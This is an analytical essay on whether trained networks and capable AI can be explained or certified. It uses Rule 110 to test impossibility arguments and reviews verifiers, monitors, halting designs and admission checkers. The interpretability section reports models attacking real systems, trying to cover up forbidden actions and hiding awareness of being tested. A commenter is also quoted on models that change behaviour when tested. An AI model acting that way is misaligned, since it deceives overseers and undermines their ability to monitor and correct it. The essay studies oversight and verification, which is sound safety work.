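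The shorter proofs of Gross and colleagues gave weaker guarantees of the network's accuracy. ARC traces this to small interactions between parts of the network that are mostly unrelated to the task. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each one. If ten interactions can each shift a score by up to 1%, they may nearly cancel out in practice, but the proof has to allow for a shift of 10% unless it can show that they do. The more a proof simplifies the network, the more of these allowances it needs, and the lower the accuracy it can guarantee.

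ARC concludes that proofs of this kind are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks, partly because it is very hard to prove the absence of a pattern. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are 0s, though there is no known reason to expect anything else. ARC would therefore assume there is no pattern until someone points one out, and make the best estimate on that basis. Wu used this approach to estimate the accuracy of the transformer that Gross and colleagues had studied, and the estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than their proofs did.

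The estimate is closer because it is not guaranteed. The argument that Antihydra never halts has the same weakness, because a hidden pattern in Antihydra's even and odd numbers could make the argument wrong. This risk may be acceptable for a network trained without interference. It is much harder to accept if someone may have hidden a fault in the weights, because the assumption that there is no hidden pattern is then the one most in doubt. ARC hopes that a thorough search for patterns alongside training would uncover such faults, but it has not yet shown this for large networks.

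### Large models

Teams that study large language models have been moving away from seeking complete explanations of them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems more directly useful for safety.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that people can now understand most of the neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many researchers had given up studying single neurons because some seemed to do several unrelated jobs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames this mostly on flaws in the design of early networks and on weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, at least 99% of the neurons in that model's last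 layer became easy to interpret. He presents his view as a working hypothesis.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of language models, also found that short descriptions can capture what neurons do and predict when they will be active. One example is a neuron for Colorado that, in rare cases, responds to tornadoes instead. A description that mentioned only Colorado would almost always be right, but an auditor may care most about the rare cases.

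Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

Even if Cammarata is right, describing every neuron would not explain a network in ARC's sense. ARC has formulas for five neurons of its 432-parameter network but still cannot deduce the network's accuracy from them. Working out what thousands of well-described neurons will do in combination is a further step.

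Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them down into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult to achieve, and other needs had become more urgent.

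Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to investigate cases in which its models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find the cause, investigators often have to know what was happening inside the model when it acted, and they can sometimes discover this without explaining the whole network.

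The team does find it tractable to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one method, which uses two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of internal values into a short text. The other tries to reconstruct the values from the text alone, and training rewards the pair for close reconstructions. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but had not mentioned this in its output.

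The training rewards texts that allow a good reconstruction, whether or not they are accurate, so the researchers checked their main findings by other means. A text can alert an auditor to a problem worth investigating, but a lack of alarming texts does not prove there is no problem. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already monitors its deployed models using tools that translate internal activity, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

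## Claims that universality rules out safe AI, and the replies

Slow progress in explaining trained networks may only mean that the work is hard, but several authors argue that explaining or certifying a capable AI is impossible. Most of them start from universality, the halting problem and irreducibility, which also make Rule 110 hard to audit. Rule 110 can test these arguments because it is universal, yet some properties of every run can be proved from its table. Any argument that would rule out such proofs for all universal systems must contain a mistake.

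### Deciding whether a program will cause harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, consider a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the most gifted people. They treat it as a program that reads the state of the world and acts on it. A controller contains the program if it stops every run that would harm people and allows every other run. Their argument goes as follows:

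1. The controller must decide in advance whether a given program, with a given input, will harm people.
2. For any Turing machine and tape, one can write a program that runs the machine and then, if the machine halts, does something harmful.
3. This program causes harm exactly when the machine halts, so a controller that was always right would solve the halting problem.
4. A superintelligence can run any program, including programs of this kind.
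5. Therefore no algorithm can contain a superintelligence.

The reduction to the halting problem is sound. It is the same proof as the one about auditing Rule 110, with harm in place of the halting block. The weak point is the assumption that a superintelligence can run any program. The conclusion needs the stronger claim that a superintelligence might actually run any program, so that the controller has to be ready for all of them.

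The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge argued in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, but engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers could also design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, yet few would call people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for choosing what to work out.

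*design implement and verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the same logic "proves too much". No algorithm can decide for every program whether it adds two numbers, but programmers write correct addition routines all the time.

Rule 110 supports these replies. No algorithm can sort all of Cook's starting rows into safe and unsafe, but counting the 1s in 14 cells is enough to certify plain ether. The proof that 01010 never reappears covers every starting row without simulating any of them, although Alfonseca and colleagues write that a solution "must simulate the execution" of the program.

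CSER overstates its case when it says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Nobody has been able to show whether Antihydra halts, though nobody designed it to be difficult. So an engineer who avoids deliberate tricks may still write a program that no one can certify.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification, which proves that software meets a specification, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They argue that a superintelligence cannot be so restricted, because to help with problems like epidemics it needs a universal programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as input. That argument is a judgement about engineering that their theorem does not support. Most software is also written in universal languages, and CSER points out that researchers have proved an operating system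 correct.

They also compare the task with the busy beaver problem. About 40 five-state machines were still unresolved when they wrote, and they thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence, with far more states, would be harder to judge. Researchers have since settled all of those machines, and the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. For example, a machine with a million states that only ever moves right is much easier to judge than Antihydra, which has six.

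They conclude that, in practice, a controller must accept some error rate, however small. But the theorem does not determine which kind of error. A controller that stops every run it cannot prove harmless will never let a harmful one through, and its only errors will be stopping harmless runs. Their definition of containment requires every harmless run to go ahead, so it excludes this controller.

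The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond what the theorem proves. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) makes the more moderate claim that guarantees of "aligned" AI behaviour "can never be total". This holds for a tool that must answer correctly about every program, but not for a proof about one system. The paper suggests asking students which product claims, taken literally, would require deciding a property of arbitrary programs, a question that auditors could also usefully ask.

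### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to an AI that changes its own code. Pérez-Acle cites a later version under a narrower title, which speaks of "algorithmic unverifiability" and no longer mentions AGI. The central argument has three parts:

1. A general AI can compute anything and can modify itself without restriction.
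2. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next modification will leave its safety unchanged. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property of staying safe.
3. Therefore only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate.

The conclusion does not follow from a theorem about all programs at once, because a certificate only has to cover one program. For example, suppose a program answers numbered questions and counts as safe if its answer to question 0 is 0. Each modification replaces the answer to question 0 with the answer to question 1, leaves the answer to question 1 unchanged, and adds 1 to every other answer.

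A program that answers 0 to question 0 and 1 to question 1 is safe now but unsafe after one modification. The conditions of the theorem hold, so no algorithm can correctly judge the safety of every program. But a program that starts by answering 0 to every question will always be safe, because its answer to question 1 supplies another 0 at each modification. A one-line proof certifies this, even though the program never stops changing because its other answers keep growing.

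Gumbau Mezquita also argues that limiting the question to finite hardware does not make general certification possible. Boris Trakhtenbrot showed in a 1950 paper that no algorithm can decide which statements of first-order logic are true in every finite structure. So a method that works for each finite machine separately does not give a general method for certifying all of them. This is an objection to Melo, Máximo and colleagues, who accept in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that alignment is undecidable in general but describe an infinite list of AIs that are provably aligned.

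Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a single method for deciding all such statements, but many of them can still be proved individually. For example, the argument that 01010 has no predecessor works on a ring of any length, so one short proof covers infinitely many finite machines.

Another theorem covers checkers that observe a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs and accept whenever all their observations are correct. For any such checker, there is a system that behaves well on those inputs, badly on others, and passes every time, even as both the system and the inputs change. This is a serious warning about testing, but Gumbau Mezquita's further claim that every checker that finishes has to work this way overlooks checkers that read the rules. If an auditor knows from a network's design that each new cell depends on only three others, checking eight cases can prove that the network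 follows Rule 110 on infinitely many rows.

The paper also rejects the idea of having one AI supervise another. It argues that a supervisor weaker than the system would miss violations, while one as strong would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. But a weak checker can establish some facts about a stronger system, though not all, and these may include the one we need to check. For example, the program that finds which blocks have no predecessor in Rule 110 needs to distinguish only 16 lists, yet it establishes permanent facts about a universal system.

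Gumbau Mezquita states several limits that bring the paper closer to its critics' views. An algorithm can certify any single finite system, though this may take an infeasible amount of work. The theorem about self-modification may not apply if the system is restricted to a small set of permitted modifications. The results also do not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

### Irreducible computation and explanation

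The claim that trained networks have no explanation rests on a different idea. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024), Wolfram studied a simplified form of training on grids in which each cell can follow a different rule at each step. The procedure changes one rule at random and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. This produced, for example, grids whose pattern survives for exactly 50 steps and then dies out. A person could build a simple grid that does this by putting one exceptional rule in the right place, but random changes normally led to complicated grids that happened to work.

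From this, Wolfram argues:

1. Training selects computations because they work, not because anyone can understand them.
2. Most of the computations it finds are irreducible.
3. An irreducible computation has no general explanation shorter than the record of its steps.
4. Therefore we should not expect a general explanation of what a trained network does.

The second premise is a conjecture, since nobody has proved even Rule 110 irreducible.

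One of Wolfram's own examples also separates explanation from certification. He looked for grids that compute the table of Rule 110 from two logical operations, AND and XOR. If the three cells are a, b and c, the new value of the middle one is

b + c + bc + abc,

with 1 + 1 counted as 0. A grid built from this formula is easy to follow. The smallest grids that do the same job have no obvious structure, and neither do those that random changes find, but they are considerably smaller than the readable one. An auditor who cannot explain a small grid can still try all eight inputs and prove that it is correct. The example does show a price for readability, but the price is size. The readable grid computes exactly the same function.

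Wolfram also describes a trade-off between guarantees and power. He writes that to know in advance what a system will do, we have to make it reducible, which keeps it from making the richest use of computation. This is nearly true by definition if "what a system will do" means everything it will do, but if it means any useful fact, the guarantee about 01010 is a counterexample. Wolfram allows for such facts with his pockets of reducible behaviour, though it remains open whether those pockets include anything we care about.

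*The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post from November 2022, applies irreducibility to safety research. Its author compares an advanced AI in its environment to an ecosystem, where many interacting parts create situations that nobody could have listed beforehand. If such a system is irreducible, the most efficient way to predict it is to run it in that exact environment, and studying its circuits offers no shortcut. The author cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from its smallest parts, as a warning. The author accepts that coarse models can make robust predictions, but only about a few things. In biology, a simple argument predicts that most species have equal numbers of male and female offspring, but few other predictions are as exact.

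The replies in the comments focus on which predictions safety requires. One commenter, Erik, notes that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a strong chess program, without running it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Researchers might likewise discover that a model computes whether it is still being tested and changes its behaviour accordingly. Erik calls this scenario unrealistically optimistic but says that irreducibility does not rule it out. He also asks how an experiment could show that a model is deceptive without giving it a chance to act on the deception.

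Another commenter, Beren, argues that networks are easier to study than brains because researchers can read every weight exactly, repeat an experiment on identical copies, and change any part at will. Beth objects that the author's argument would make people unpredictable too, although we predict them fairly well from their goals and habits. The author agrees, and explains that the intended point was how hard it is to find someone's intentions by examining their brain. That claim is much weaker than saying no shortcut exists, and experiments can test it. A further comment criticises the concept itself for treating how hard a system is to predict as a yes-or-no question rather than a matter of degree.

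One commenter defended the post by pointing out that an AI's effects depend on the whole world around it, which no inspection of the AI can reveal. For Rule 110, the corresponding problem is an unknown starting row. An invariant is most useful in this situation, because it holds whatever the rest of the row contains. But Rule 110 also gives the post some support, because none of the permanent facts that coarse-graining has produced about it makes the halting block predictable. Researchers have to find out for each system whether a coarse description answers the safety question.

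### Readable rules and expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues from the history of AI. Expert systems were programs, popular in the 1980s, whose makers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as IF–THEN rules. They worked in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach. Cheng uses them in a proof by contradiction about large language models (LLMs):

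1. Suppose that someone could fully explain an LLM.
2. A set of human-readable rules would then describe its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than LLMs.
5. The rules therefore cannot describe everything the LLM does, which is a contradiction.

Rule 110 shows that a system with readable rules need not be weak. A child could read its eight IF–THEN rules, yet with the right starting row they can carry out any computation, including every calculation inside an LLM. The failure of expert systems reflects how much knowledge people managed to write down by hand in the 1980s, not a limit on what rules can do.

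Cheng could reply that the starting row would then have to contain the LLM's billions of weights, and nobody would call that an explanation. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument to one about the amount of detail. Cheng would then have to show that no shorter description exists, which historical evidence about expert systems cannot do.

Even a successful proof would establish only that some capabilities cannot be explained from the rules. Cheng's title makes the much stronger claim that the valuable capabilities are precisely the unexplainable ones. ARC's 10-parameter network is a small counterexample to the general idea, because ARC can fully explain its only valuable capability.

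Cheng also argues that LLMs cannot explain themselves because Gödel's theorem prevents a complex system from fully describing itself from within. The theorem limits what a consistent theory can prove, but it does not stop a program from containing a complete copy of its own text.

Cheng accepts that interpretability research is valuable for finding dangerous blind spots and understanding parts of a model. For safety, Cheng advises limiting what a model is permitted to do rather than trusting its intentions, much as countries guard nuclear weapons with physical barriers instead of relying on soldiers' good character. This advice depends only on the premise that nobody fully understands the models today.

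### Alignment in general

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues more broadly that even if people agree on a target for an AI's behaviour, nobody can guarantee that the AI will meet it under open-ended conditions. The argument rests partly on computational limits. For instance, checking simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and checking programs in general is undecidable.

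Großmann describes these as worst-case results, which do not show that every system or property is hard to verify. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified problems may be solvable, does not consider every alignment problem unsolvable, and still sees value in alignment research. "Not solvable" therefore means that no general guarantee is available, and in that sense the claim agrees with what Rule 110 shows.

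The paper cites Alfonseca and colleagues as showing that a monitor cannot decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm, but their theorem is about predicting a program's whole run. A monitor can easily check the current row of Rule 110 for a forbidden pattern. Monitoring real AI is hard for other reasons, including that harm seldom has a fixed pattern.

Großmann's other reasons do not depend on computability, and the replies about particular programs do not address them. Training rewards a measurable stand-in for what people want, and a model may learn the stand-in instead. Useful and harmful knowledge also overlap. For example, a model that knows of a secret flaw in a widely used cryptographic library may reveal it by writing code that avoids it. Rare failures also add up. A model that fails once in a million uses fails a thousand times a day if people use it a billion times a day.

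The claim that alignment is not sufficient rests on the observation that safe parts can form an unsafe whole. In one experiment that Großmann cites, groups of AI agents pursued business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. The paper acknowledges that none of the experiments began with agents known to be perfectly aligned. The general point is proved in a simple setting by Noronha's mixture of three predictable rules, which together reproduce Rule 110. An auditor who certifies components one at a time therefore needs a separate argument about how they interact.

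### Publishing the rules

The opposite mistake is to think that publishing a system's code or weights is enough to establish its safety. This assumption is common, though hardly anyone defends it explicitly. *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, a forum post about whether AIs could learn one another's intentions from source code, remarks that such an analysis "would make intuitive sense to most people". Wolfram writes that scientists have traditionally made a similar assumption, usually expecting that anyone who found a system's underlying rules could predict it fairly easily.

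Rule 110 was public for years before anyone knew it was universal. Publishing the starting row as well would not always help, as the row that tests Goldbach's conjecture shows. Researchers also have full access to Antihydra and to ARC's 432-parameter network, but the open questions about them remain unsettled.

Publishing the rules lets outsiders look for a proof and check proofs that others offer. The guarantee about 01010, for example, follows from Rule 110's table, and no amount of watching the automaton run could have established it.

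The forum post goes too far when it concludes that an agent could not reliably determine how even an exact clone makes decisions. Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but two clones can compare their texts symbol by symbol. If the texts match, each knows that the other would do the same in the same situation, even if neither can predict what that would be.

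## Ways of making a system certifiable

The impossibility results apply to a checker that must judge every program correctly, and engineers can avoid them by giving something up. They can refuse programs that are hard to judge, require a proof from the author, limit how long each program runs, or block a forbidden action when a program attempts it. How much they give up depends on the method, and for Rule 110 it is sometimes surprisingly little.

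### Admitting only what a checker can prove safe

Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, the core of the operating system, through a facility called eBPF. A faulty program there can bring down the whole machine, so a verifier reads each program first and, as Pérez-Acle describes it, admits only those it can prove safe. For example, if a program reads a table at a position it has computed, the verifier must establish that the position always lies inside the table. If it can't, it rejects the program, even when the programmer knows the position is always valid. The programmer then has to rewrite the program in a form the verifier can prove safe.

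Pérez-Acle's admission theorem states when a conservative checker of this kind can do its job. Let P be the set of all permitted programs, and let O be the programs that the checker is obliged to admit, such as those that its users depend on. The set A of programs that it does admit must satisfy

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

so A has to include everything in O and nothing outside P. A checker that always reaches a verdict exists if and only if some such A is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can tell for every program whether it belongs to A. If the checker may leave some programs waiting forever, A only has to be confirmable. The proof is short, because a checker that always answers is itself an algorithm for the set it admits, and any algorithm for a suitable A can serve as the checker.

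The checker has a choice only about the programs that it may, but need not, admit. If it must admit every safe program, it has no choice and the task is impossible. But if O contains only the two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, the task is easy. Although there are infinitely many of these programs, they are all safe and a checker can recognise them by their form.

Pérez-Acle examined every machine of a simple kind with three, four and five states to measure how many safe machines a crude checker rejects. The simplest safe list includes a machine only if none of its states performs the forbidden act. Of the 2,744 machines with three states, 1,850 were safe, and the list included 71.9% of those. With five states there were more than five million machines, and the share fell to 47.3%. The list wrongly excludes a machine when one of its states would perform the forbidden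 act but the run never reaches that state, and larger machines can have more such states. For confidentiality, a list of machines that never publish anything included even fewer of the compliant machines, with the share falling from 35.3% to 10.9%.

Undecidability did not cause these losses. Because the machines are finite, a more careful checker could recover every safe machine that the list refused.

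The same crude list works well on Rule 110. Suppose authors submit a Turing machine and its tape instead of a finished starting row. The auditor reads each machine's table once, refuses any machine that has an instruction to halt, and translates the rest into starting rows with Cook's algorithm. A machine without such an instruction never halts, so the halting block 01101001101000 never appears in the resulting runs.

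The admitted rows have a permanent guarantee and can still carry out any computation. A programmer can take a universal Turing machine and replace each instruction to halt with instructions that write a special mark and then move the head back and forth forever, leaving the answer intact. The new machine computes everything the old one did, and the mark on the simulated tape shows when the answer is ready.

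The auditor rejects some safe rows. Antihydra probably runs forever, but the auditor has to reject it because its table contains an instruction to halt. The guarantee covers only the halting block. Determining whether the special mark ever appears is as hard as determining whether the original machine halts, so the method would fail if the mark itself stood for unsafe behaviour. The method works for acts a system can do without, such as writing to a protected file, because the engineer can remove the means of performing them.

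### Asking the author for a proof

With proof-carrying code, the author sends a proof of safety along with the program. The user's checker accepts the program only if every step of the proof is valid and the conclusion is about that program. The author has to find the proof, which may be very hard, but the user needs only a simple checker and does not have to trust the author.

For Rule 110, the author could submit a starting row with an invariant that rules out the forbidden block, such as a finite list of excluded blocks. If a row has no such list, the author could write a proof in a language such as Lean.

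This method admits rows that the crude list excludes. A machine that searches for a counterexample to the weaker form of Goldbach's conjecture has an instruction to halt, but its author could attach the proof that no counterexample exists. The method could not admit the row for Goldbach's conjecture itself until somebody proves the conjecture. No computing power is lost, because a universal machine without an instruction to halt has a one-line proof that it never halts. The method still excludes safe rows for which nobody has found a proof, and infinitely many safe rows have no proof that the checker would accept.

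### Limiting the length of a run

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that can also store and run programs. Its programming language allows endless loops, but each operation uses "gas" and every transaction has a gas limit, so no transaction can run forever. If the gas runs out, the program stops and Ethereum undoes the program's changes.

If a program is stopped after T steps, the auditor only has to find out whether it performs the forbidden act within those steps. By Pérez-Acle's theorem on checking speed, this can take about as long as running the program. The program can still do harm within the limit, since a harmful act may take only a few steps.

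If Rule 110 stops at row T, an auditor who knows the starting row can compute every row and determine whether the forbidden block appears. The system is no longer universal, but it can still finish any Turing machine computation whose length is below some fixed root of T, because the improved translation slows computations down only polynomially. The certificate no longer holds if the operator raises T, because the block could appear in the first added row.

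### Blocking the forbidden act

A runtime monitor watches a program as it runs and blocks the forbidden operation when the program attempts it. The monitor accepts any program and does not have to predict anything. But users cannot know beforehand whether a program will finish or the monitor will stop it partway.

A monitor for Rule 110 could compute each new row, search it for the forbidden block, and release the row only if the block is absent. The search is finite even though the row is infinite, because the row's sides repeat and its irregular middle grows by at most one cell per step at each end. When the forbidden block is the halting block, the monitor doesn't reduce Rule 110's computing power. In Cook's rows, that block appears only after the simulated machine has halted, so the monitor never interrupts an unfinished computation.

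Monitors work less well for other requirements. If a program must eventually answer every request, no delay proves that it has failed. Adding a deadline would let a monitor detect failure, but it would also change the requirement. A monitor also cannot detect that a program leaks a secret bit, because that requires comparing two runs and the monitor observes only one. Blocking an act helps only where stopping is safe, which it may not be for a program flying an aircraft.

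Pérez-Acle recommends wording requirements so that a visible act establishes compliance, as in "publishes a signed attestation before acting". An observer can then confirm compliance by watching the program. However, a program can meet such a requirement and then cause harm, so the wording helps only if the visible act itself gives some protection.

### Systems built to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI systems that always halt. They assume that there is already a judge, a program that decides whether an AI's output is acceptable for a given input. An AI is aligned in their sense if the judge accepts its output for every input. No algorithm can recognise every aligned AI, so they want engineers to assemble systems from parts and operations that provably preserve alignment, instead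 of testing arbitrary systems afterwards.

Their simplest example is a neural network with a fixed number of layers, which always finishes. If its inputs are L bits long, one could in principle run the judge on all 2ᴸ cases. A filter is much cheaper:

1. The network computes its output.
2. The judge examines the output.
3. If the judge accepts it, the system passes it on. Otherwise, the system returns a stock answer that the judge is known to accept.

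The combined system produces an output the judge accepts on every input, even if nobody understands the network. But it has to run the judge every time, and the stock answers may be of little use. Both the network and the judge must halt, because the judge cannot check an output that never arrives. Melo and colleagues regard writing the judge as the main practical difficulty.

Loops can break the guarantee. A language model normally writes until it produces an end token, which might never come, so the surrounding software cuts it off after a fixed number of tokens. An agent adds an outer loop that may have no such limit. Also, a judge that has approved each reply separately has not approved their combined effect. Melo and colleagues suggest putting a step counter on the outer loop, or building the model so that it must enter a final state after a certain number of steps. They suggest only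 about 32 final states, so that specialists could examine every one.

They also suggest giving the system a utility function

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds every possible reward. This is a weaker safeguard than a counter. It makes stopping the better choice, but only for a system that really does maximise U, and training may produce one that does not.

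Melo and colleagues argue that halting makes alignment decidable, though possibly still infeasible to check, and are clear that it does not make a system aligned. Even decidability requires a further condition. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs some Turing machine for n steps, and prints "halted" or "still running". The program stops on every input, but if the judge accepts only "still running", it is aligned exactly when the Turing machine never halts. No algorithm can therefore decide alignment for all programs of this kind.

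The missing condition is one limit on the number of steps that holds for all inputs. A program that always stops within T steps can read only a limited amount of its input, which leaves finitely many cases to check. The step counter provides such a limit, but a proof that the program eventually stops on every input does not.

Rule 110 always produces another row, so it would need a counter to stop it, which would reduce its computing power as much as a gas limit would. A filter could replace any row that contains the forbidden block with a row of 0s. The rule leaves only that row unchanged, so the system would stay there forever.

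### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

A neural network verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the range or to find a counterexample, and it may run out of time before doing either.

The basic method passes ranges through the network. If an input x lies between 0 and 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(2x − 1) also lies between 0 and 1. Repeating this for each neuron in turn gives a range for every output. These ranges include every value that can occur, but they can be too wide. For example, if two neurons both equal x, their difference is always 0, but their ranges alone would allow anything from −1 to 1. The best verifiers therefore also record approximately how each neuron depends on the input. If the ranges are still too wide, they split the problem into cases, for instance one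 where a neuron is positive and another where it is 0. Every split can double the number of cases, which is also why ARC could not go through its 432-parameter network region by region.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how well current tools perform. The main track had 3,373 problems about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The problems included these:

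| Network | Parameters | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | The certificate is valid everywhere in a bounded space of states |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right class |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice to turn obeys a given rule for whole ranges of situations |
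| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | An image keeps its class if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | An image keeps its class when selected pixels, or all of them, change slightly |

Even the largest of these networks is small compared with a language model with billions of parameters. The vision transformers have only two or three layers because transformers are so difficult to verify.

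Most of the proofs also cover only a small neighbourhood around one input. A proof about one image does not apply to the next, and a paraphrase outside the neighbourhood is not covered even if it means the same thing. The control-system certificates come closer to what a safety auditor wants, because they cover every state within the bounds. For a language model, the first obstacle is that nobody can write "gives no harmful answer" as a condition on the output numbers.

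Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this can make them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and the verifier could certify 66.0%. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could certify 35.5%. Making the first network wider raised its accuracy to 85.4% but lowered the certified share to 60.3%, and more than twice as many checks ran out of time.

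Verifiers can be wrong too. The organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the tool in fourth place and 955 for a tool with a last-minute bug. They recorded none for Vibecheck, which settled 3,108 problems and came second. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. But the correct answer is usually unknown, so a false proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Many verifiers also model the network with exact arithmetic, although real networks round their numbers. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check, as in proof-carrying code.

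For a network trained on Rule 110, such as Wei's, a verifier could prove that the network computes all eight lines of the rule table correctly even if the cell values are slightly off. If the proof covers every error that can arise, the network can run for any number of steps without going wrong, and it keeps the rule's full computing power. A verifier could also stack t copies of the network and try to prove that no starting row in a given range produces a forbidden block at step t. This method could not prove that the block never appears at any step, because that would require an infinite stack.

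### Circuits with provable guarantees

Verifiers can also check explanations. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit on a sample of inputs, so it may differ from the full network on an untested input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, rule this out for a continuous region of inputs. They give the network and a copy of the circuit the same input, and hold the components missing from the circuit at fixed values. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance in that region.

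The fixed values are somewhat arbitrary, so Hadad and colleagues add a second guarantee. They let the missing components take any combination of values that an input from the region could produce in the full network. The circuit's output on a set of reference inputs must still stay within the tolerance.

A third guarantee concerns superfluous parts. Hadad and colleagues illustrate it with a network whose inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1. It has six components: v₁ equals x₂, v₂ and v₃ both equal x₁, v₄ and v₅ both equal x₁ + x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The output is the sum of all six, with 1 + 1 counted as 0, so it always equals x₂. Several circuits give the same output:

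| Guarantee | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is indispensable | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the circuit | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit is misleading because v₂ and v₃ cancel out and can be removed together. Stricter guarantees also take more runs of the verifier. For a network with 1,000 components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about ten runs, while finding a locally minimal one may take on the order of a million.

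In experiments on image-recognition networks, the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found with a verifier stayed faithful throughout the chosen region, while circuits found by sampling could fail after a tiny change to the input. Verification removes one of the doubts that Adolfi and colleagues raised about discovered circuits, but only within that region. It doesn't show that the network's answers are right or that a person can understand the circuit.

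An auditor may learn little about a long run from a proof that a simplified network behaves like the original. Consider a network that, like Gray's transformer, has one hidden unit for each of the eight lines of Rule 110. A suitable constant can replace the five units for the lines that give 1, because the new value is 1 whenever none of the other three units is active. Checking the eight cases proves that the smaller circuit is correct for every row. However, it can still run every program that Rule 110 can, and the auditor is no better able to tell whether the halting block will appear.
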